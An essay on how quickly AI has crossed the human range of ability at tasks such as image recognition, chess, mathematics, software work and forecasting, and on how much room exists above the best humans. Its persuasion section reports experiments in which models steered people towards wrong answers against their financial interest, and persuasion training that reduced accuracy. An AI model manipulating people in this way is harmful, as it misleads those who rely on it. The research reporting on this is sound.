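AI crossed the human range relatively quickly in image recognition. ImageNet is a large set of photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. This fits the fact that nearly everyone recognises objects well without lessons, which leaves little human range to cross.

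Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs, is an example that covers only the top of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* takes its benchmark from studies in which ophthalmologists caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program caught 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, so it was better than the average expert at detecting the disease and worse at ruling it out. In 2016 a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about as good as eight ophthalmologists who saw the same images. Johnson says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, although 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

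### Why slow crossings fill the record

Scott Alexander's readers objected that people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance, which favours tasks where AI crosses the human range slowly. The surviving records add to this bias. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers test some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to say when machines reached beginner level. If a machine crosses the whole range in a few months, researchers may never publish a beginner-level result from which to measure the crossing time.

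AI Impacts' list could be missing tasks on which machines crossed the human range quickly, such as arithmetic, which it did not study. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, did 5,000 additions a second in 1945, and electronic computers never spent years adding at human speeds.

So we can't infer from these games how long AI typically takes to cross the human range. But AI didn't cross it quickly in these games, which disproves the stronger claim that it does so at every task.

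A long crossing also doesn't prove that people differ enormously in each ability a task requires. A weakness that hardly any people share may keep the machine below the best of them. Chess programs were better than any person at spotting short tactical tricks long before they could beat a champion, and many strong players thought the programs' poor grasp of strategy would always hold them back. Suppose a machine takes five years to cross the human range in calculation and five in strategy, but enters the range in strategy 30 years after it does in calculation. If calculation alone is enough to beat weak players but beating the best takes both, the crossing at chess lasts 35 years.

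AI Impacts itself warns against generalising from board games. Champions have practised for most of their lives, which widens the range of human skill at these games, whereas training may make less difference to general intelligence.

### From GPT-2 to a disproof of Erdős

Until about 2020 nearly every AI did one kind of thing, so it made little sense to ask when a machine as a whole had reached the village idiot's level. The question made more sense for language models, and in 2023 someone on an online forum used them to test the diagram. If GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was roughly at chimpanzee level, and GPT-4, from March 2023, was above the village idiot, then AI had crossed the diagram's long gap from chimpanzee to village idiot in about four years. On the diagram, the remaining step to Einstein is tiny by comparison, so it should take a year at most. The writer thought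 this very unlikely and offered it as a reason to doubt the diagram.

No AI reached Einstein's level within that year. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. The conjecture, made in 1946, is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for 80 years, so disproving it could reasonably count as Einstein-level work.

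That was 38 months after GPT-4, which had itself come 49 months after GPT-2. By these milestones, AI crossed the human range in about three-quarters of the time it took to cross the gap below. Yudkowsky's drawing, in which the village idiot and Einstein almost touch, implies a far shorter crossing, while the alternative scales imply a much longer one. On the scale that Shulman attributed to some academics, the chimpanzee is one step below the village idiot and Einstein is four steps above. At 49 months a step, AI would reach Einstein in the middle of 2039. Alexander's Zoological IQ gives 2043.

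Other choices of rungs give very different results.

| Bottom rung | Village idiot | Einstein | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | Erdős conjecture (2026) | 49 months | 38 months |
| GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Erdős conjecture (2026) | 16 months | 71 months |
| GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | Olympiad gold (2025) | 49 months | 28 months |
| Start of AI research (1956) | GPT-4 (2023) | Erdős conjecture (2026) | 67 years | 3 years |

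In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. Few people would call that Einstein's level, but it shows how much estimates of the crossing time can vary. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, Yudkowsky's drawing looks almost perfect. Bostrom told the story the same way in his TED talk, with AI starting from zero.

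GPT-2 is a poor match for a chimpanzee, because it wrote mostly grammatical English, which no chimpanzee has done, and could do almost nothing that chimpanzees do. People who replied to the forum post also disagreed about whether GPT-4 matched a village idiot. One said it was far below a village idiot at most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, such as controlling a floppy body in a complicated world. Another replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees. If matching a village idiot includes doing ordinary housework, AI had not yet done so when it disproved Erdős's conjecture.

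Yudkowsky conceded part of the point in a 2023 interview, saying that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He thought his mistake was predictable, because it is easier to imagine a machine with every ability than one with only some.

### A ladder of school grades

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI models to schoolchildren instead of animals. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He attributed this progress to growth in effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold between 2023 and the end of 2027, roughly as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He therefore expected another jump in ability of the same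 size, from the high-school student to a system that could do an AI researcher's job.

This ladder puts GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, which is already within the human range, so the crossing begins there. If it ends with the Erdős result, it took a little over seven years. That is more than twice as long as on the forum writer's ladder, even though both ladders rank the same AI systems.

Extending the grades in a straight line assumes that a year of preschool equals a year of graduate school, and nothing supports that assumption. The line has no better basis than the spacing between the mouse and the chimpanzee on the intelligence scale. By these grades, the models went from the level of a 4-year-old to that of a 17-year-old in 49 months. Another 38 months at that pace would add ten years and put them at age 27 in May 2026, about when many people finish a doctorate. That is too low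 for mathematics, since new PhDs seldom settle famous 80-year-old problems.

### METR's time horizons

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by levels of human ability. Skilled professionals first do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is the typical time taken by those who succeed. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

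GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025, and it had been doubling every seven months or so since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the start of 2026, and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new, harder tasks and reported horizons of up to 27 hours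 on those with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, describes the longest tasks more loosely as about a working week. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026 and by March thought her forecasts much too conservative. METR's 27 hours is close to that guess, and a 40-hour week would be at the top of the 15 to 40 hours she had thought most likely, but both comparisons are loose because the tasks changed.

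The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

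However, a steady doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

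Time horizons show very fast progress at well-defined technical work, measured against skilled people. They don't place a model between the village idiot and Einstein. The village idiot probably couldn't do even a short cybersecurity task, and neither could Einstein without training.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work, which is messier than the benchmark tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI were improving as fast on real work as on the benchmark, a 33-fold difference would mean a lag of about 18 months. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly on real work, so the lag would be longer. Some of the difference may come from his extrapolation, which gives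 the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. METR reported a similar horizon of 27 hours in November, but at the easier standard of 50% reliability.

AI lags in judgment too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The staff still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar was evidently lower than usefulness. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. By METR's measures, then, AI has passed many professionals at tasks with checkable answers but is still somewhere inside the human range at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

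### Exam questions and open problems

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that specialists wrote in subjects from classics to chemistry. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as web search.

It is hard to say what range AI crossed in those 22 months, though the crossing looks fast. A typical adult would get almost nothing right, and a leading chemist would get some of the chemistry questions right and little else. No single person would score near the top. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores in general are only ordinal, and these are too, so they can rank test-takers but not measure how far apart they are.

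AI is easier to compare with people in mathematics. In March 2023 GPT-4 took the AMC 10, an American contest for pupils up to tenth grade, and got 30 points out of 150, less than the 37.5 given for leaving every question blank. The olympiad gold came 28 months later and the Erdős result ten months after that.

Much larger results followed in the second half of 2026. In July the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refutes two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. In November a proof made with AI appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how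 the prime numbers are distributed. The same month OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization.

A machine can solve an open problem without being better than the best mathematicians. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but it could do very little else. The results of 2026 are different because they span several fields and came close together. People still chose many of the problems, guided some of the work and rewrote some of the proofs. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that the real aim of mathematics is understanding. At proving theorems, though, AI has crossed or nearly crossed the human range, less than four years after it scored lower than a blank sheet would.

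### Which spacing fits which task

For board games and StarCraft, Hofstadter's version of the line fits best. Machines reached beginner level almost as soon as anyone tried, then took decades to reach the level of the strongest players. Yudkowsky's version fits naming objects in pictures, where machines took a long time to reach the human range but crossed it quickly.

Robots still fail at most housework, so AI has not reached the lower end of the human range there, and the crossing can't yet be timed. In software, AI has moved very quickly through well-defined tasks but much more slowly through work where someone first has to find out what the task is.

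In mathematics, the time AI took to cross the human range looks short or long depending on the unit as well as the starting point. Computers have been proving theorems since 1956. On a line marked in years since then, a contest entrant who scores below a blank sheet and a solver of famous problems are very close together, like the village idiot and Einstein in Yudkowsky's drawing. But developers did not put the same effort into each year. They almost certainly used far more computing power in the three years between GPT-4 and the Erdős result than in all the decades before GPT-4. On a line marked in computing power, which is a closer measure of the effort of building each machine, those three years would take up most of the length.

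## How much room there is above the best humans

By late 2026 AI had reached, or nearly reached, the level of the best mathematicians at proving theorems. How far it can go past them depends on the headroom, which is how much it is possible to outperform the best human at a task. Headroom ranges from none at some tasks to so much at others that nobody knows the limit, but the diagram shows it as one long empty stretch to the right of Einstein.

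### How headroom varies between tasks

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) leaves no room above the best humans. A careful child can learn to play it perfectly, and a perfect player never loses, so the best a machine can do against that child is draw. Draughts has about 500 billion billion possible positions, but there was still very little room above Marion Tinsley, who lost only a handful of games in his last 45 years and drew six games with the computer program Chinook. In 2007 the team behind Chinook proved by computer that draughts also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

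Chess has much more room above the best humans. In late 2025 Magnus Carlsen had a rating of about 2840, while Stockfish, the strongest chess program, had about 3650 on a widely used list of computer ratings. If both ratings were on one scale, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in every hundred games. But they aren't, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and the programs on the list play only each other. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would widen the apparent gap to Carlsen without changing the predicted results between programs.

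Handicaps avoid this problem. Scott Alexander uses them in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten. When a computer first beat the human chess champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put people back ahead. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander puts a three-pawn handicap at about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

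Even in chess, there is a limit to how far play can surpass that of the best humans. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and take days over each move, and nearly all games between the leading players end in draws. This suggests that their play is already close to perfect.

Predicting near-random events has very little headroom. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

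p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true chance of 60%, the irreducible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01, for an expected score of 0.25. A perfect forecaster therefore beats that person by only 0.01, and beats a good forecaster who says 57% by less than 0.001.

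However, the true chance depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose the favourite wins 60% of a certain kind of match, but its chance is 90% in half of those matches and 30% in the other half, depending on an injury that few people know about. A forecaster who always knows about the injury has an expected score of (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.15. So some of the error that seems irreducible may come from a lack of information.

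### Whether people could already be near the limit

In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly objects to the belief that intelligence can grow forever. He says every known physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence probably does too. He asks what evidence there is that the limit isn't at our level or only slightly above it.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who describes intelligence as unlimited, but a finite limit can still be very far away. Speed is one of Kelly's examples, and light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Chess shows that people can also be well below the limit at a mental task, even one that some practise all their lives.

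The physicist David Deutsch gives a deeper reason to doubt that any mind could be to us as we are to chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Like Demis Hassabis, he starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense, and that people can also create new explanations about any subject. If so, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with tools, from pencil and paper to computers. He compares belief in a mind whose ideas we could never grasp to belief in the supernatural.

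If Deutsch is right, Tim Urban's staircase is wrong, because no step above ours is beyond our understanding. But Deutsch's argument is much weaker as a limit on performance. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 11,000 years to work out a single word by hand, and could follow every instruction correctly without understanding why the program produced that word.

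Deutsch would let the person use a computer, which solves the problem of time, but then the machine does most of the work. On his view, nearly everyone is a universal explainer, including both the village idiot and Einstein, yet only Einstein discovered general relativity. If two universal explainers can differ that much in what they achieve, a machine could differ as much from Einstein without contradicting Deutsch's claim about universality.

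### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present mind or organisation across many general fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

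A limit on the quality of thought would not rule out superintelligence through speed or through many minds working together. Deutsch's argument rules out only a kind of quality superintelligence, since he accepts that machines could have more speed and memory. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one like ours but faster, and a "global supermind" made of millions of dumb ones. A machine that thought exactly as well as a good scientist but 1,000 times as fast would do almost three years of thinking in a day.

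Speed and numbers can't always replace quality, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. He won, although he said he had never put as much effort into a game. A large group helps most when its members can divide up a problem or recognise a good idea once one of them has had it.

Bostrom uses physical comparisons to argue that minds could be much faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light in a vacuum is 2.5 million times as fast.

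A chip runs through about ten million times as many cycles per second as a brain, but a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast. A brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, so it does far more in one two-hundredth of a second than a chip does in one cycle. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, though he considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. A single high-end AI chip from 2022 can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. By this estimate one chip roughly matches one brain, and the machine's larger advantage is that a company can run hundreds of thousands of chips together.

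These comparisons show that the brain is far from the physical limits on computation, but they don't show how much room for improvement there is at any particular task. For example, no amount of computing power can bring a forecaster's expected Brier score below 0.24 on a truly random event with a 60% chance of happening.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of possible performance on many important tasks. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades.

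"AI as Normal Technology" rejects pictures that rank species along a spectrum of intelligence, because intelligence is poorly defined across species and can't be measured on a one-dimensional scale. The paper also argues that these pictures should track power, the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence, and that people have gained power mainly through tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but think that few real-world tasks expose human limitations so badly. In many other fields, they expect that much of the error is unavoidable and that people already perform close to that limit. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that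 AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, replied later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply defends the idea of superintelligence with a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who "proved" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

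Like Felten's center fielders, the jumbo jet comparison shows that "much smarter than people" can have a clear meaning, but not that anyone can build such a machine. To argue that someone can, AI Futures Project points to exceptional people. The most skilled person in a city of a million is usually better than the most skilled person in a village of 100, and someone elsewhere in the world is better than both. If ability follows a bell curve, these three people would be about 2.5, 4.9 and 6.4 standard deviations above average. Nothing suggests that the third has reached the limit of what is possible.

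This is persuasive about ability, but in some tasks more ability stops improving results long before anyone reaches the limit of ability. In noughts and crosses, for example, the best player among eight billion people is no better than the best among a hundred.

The AI Futures Project also points out that people have repeatedly underestimated how good forecasting could get. In 1980 the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually accurate records, and other researchers then improved on individuals by combining their forecasts. But past improvement doesn't show how much more is possible. The men's 100-metre record fell from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, and no one expects a sprinter to run it in five seconds.

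A better reason to expect some room above human forecasters is that natural selection never favored our ancestors for scoring well on probability forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if people had ended up exactly at the limit. The AI Futures Project grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

### Forecasting as a test

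In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that AI had caught up with human superforecasters. He asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Such a system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. This one took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but they could all be wrong, and nobody will know the outcome for years.

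Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that he expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and vastly better at most other things. He thinks most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather. Reeves had co-written a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The study found that markets were only slightly more accurate than very simple statistical models at predicting American football and baseball results and film revenues.

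Forecasting would therefore be a poor test of whether superintelligence matters. Reeves compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI will never be better than people at Candy Land, but that is no reason to expect people to keep up with AI at other tasks.

Alexander answered that sport is unusually hard to predict because its organisers want it to be. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch if the result were certain. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where most questions concern geopolitics, professionals beat that constant forecast by 0.13. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

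Even if it does, Alexander expects modest gains. He imagined a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that does happen, and estimated that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. If the AI is well calibrated, so that events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, its average Brier score on questions the market puts at 50% would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. Alexander got his range by assuming that AI's lead over people would match various earlier leads, including the one in chess, so the range is an illustration rather than a measurement.

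Metaculus has the most direct evidence, because it gives the same questions to its professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better, and zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
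| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the 95% confidence interval for the second quarter of 2025 ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the Pros were clearly ahead. In summer 2026, ten Pros faced a team of the ten best bots, and the difference was far too small to show which side was better. If the sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the Pros still beat every bot in an individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the summer result applies to the best AI forecasters, not to AI forecasters in general.

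ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. That system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

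But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute compared the two groups by statistical extrapolation. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the newer systems and the superforecasters did not answer any of the same questions. He wants a contest in which both have the same questions, start time and access to information. His company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasting and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. It applies much less to the Metaculus results, although Hatch says that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters in his company's sense.

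The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has caught up with top forecasters without clearly passing them. They also fit Alexander's, because AI that keeps improving would have to match top forecasters before passing them. The bots' score hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, but one season is too short to show whether progress has stopped or only paused.

AI already has a large lead in speed. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, which is 80 times as fast if his week is 40 hours. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He still thinks their judgment is generally worse, but he now believes judgment matters less than he thought, because people often use it in place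 of analysis they don't have time to do. In Bostrom's terms, AI forecasters have some of the advantages of speed superintelligence without a clear advantage in quality.

### Persuasion experiments

The evidence on persuasion is more mixed, partly because researchers rarely compare AI with the most persuasive people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without that information, its advantage was not statistically significant.

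Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In their 2025 experiment, 1,242 people took part in a quiz with cash rewards, and a persuader tried to steer each quiz-taker towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz-takers chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time with the AI and 60% with a human. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were about 46% and 35%, so the AI was better at getting people to act against their financial interest. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

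A 2025 meta-analysis by Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, language models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The studies varied widely, so this average could hide a real advantage in some settings.

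Ordinary language models are also some way below the limit of what AI can do. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied 76,977 people and 19 models and found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive (*Science*, December 2025). Methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study didn't compare the improved models with skilled human campaigners, so it doesn't show that there is room above the best people.

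All these experiments used models that are well out of date. In AGI Friday, Reeves accepts persuasion as a meaningful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view but is not convinced that AI is already superhuman at it. A fair test would need current models, professional persuaders and listeners who stand to lose something they care about.

### Better at a task or more powerful in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between skill and power holds even where AI has an enormous lead. Stockfish plays chess far better than Carlsen, but this gives it no influence over anything except chess games. Human power has also depended on more than intelligence. People have had much the same brains for perhaps 300,000 years, but they gained most of their power over their surroundings in the last 10,000, as they accumulated tools, crops and institutions.

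A small advantage at the right task can also bring a great deal of power. Suppose a forecaster wins 54% of even-money bets and stakes 8% of their current money on each. After 1,000 bets with 540 wins, they will have about 25 times their starting money, if other people keep accepting the bets. So even the limited room for improvement that Reeves expects in forecasting could be very profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that it isn't more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. This is true almost by definition if people can always copy the AI's answer. Anyone who plays Stockfish's moves is as good at chess as Stockfish. But the person contributes nothing to the moves, and plays worse whenever they wrongly overrule the program. Using AI keeps people powerful only if they can still judge what it is doing and stop it when they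 need to.

Kelly gives another reason why better thinking might not bring much more power. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking, because scientists don't yet have the data. They have to run experiments, many of which give contradictory results and so require more experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, place burdens on society that limit how quickly anyone can run them.

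The AI Futures Project replies that the number of experiments needed depends on how much the learner learns from each one. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars' slow progress reflects AI's inefficient learning rather than a limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. The reply is strongest where the data already exist but people have failed to interpret them. More efficient learning can't shorten a five-year trial of a drug's long-term effects.

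By November 2026 the sceptics relied less on the argument that people are near the limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they now put most weight on how fast people and organisations change, which they think will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

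Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the total falls from 12 years to just over eight, and even instant discovery would save only two more weeks. Kapoor and colleagues start from this limit and ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the testing.

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help remove such obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also thinks the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still slow to adopt official AI tools. But to get a government to rewrite its rules for drug trials, AI would have to be far better than the best humans at persuasion and politics, and the evidence that this is possible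 is much weaker than it is for chess or mathematics.
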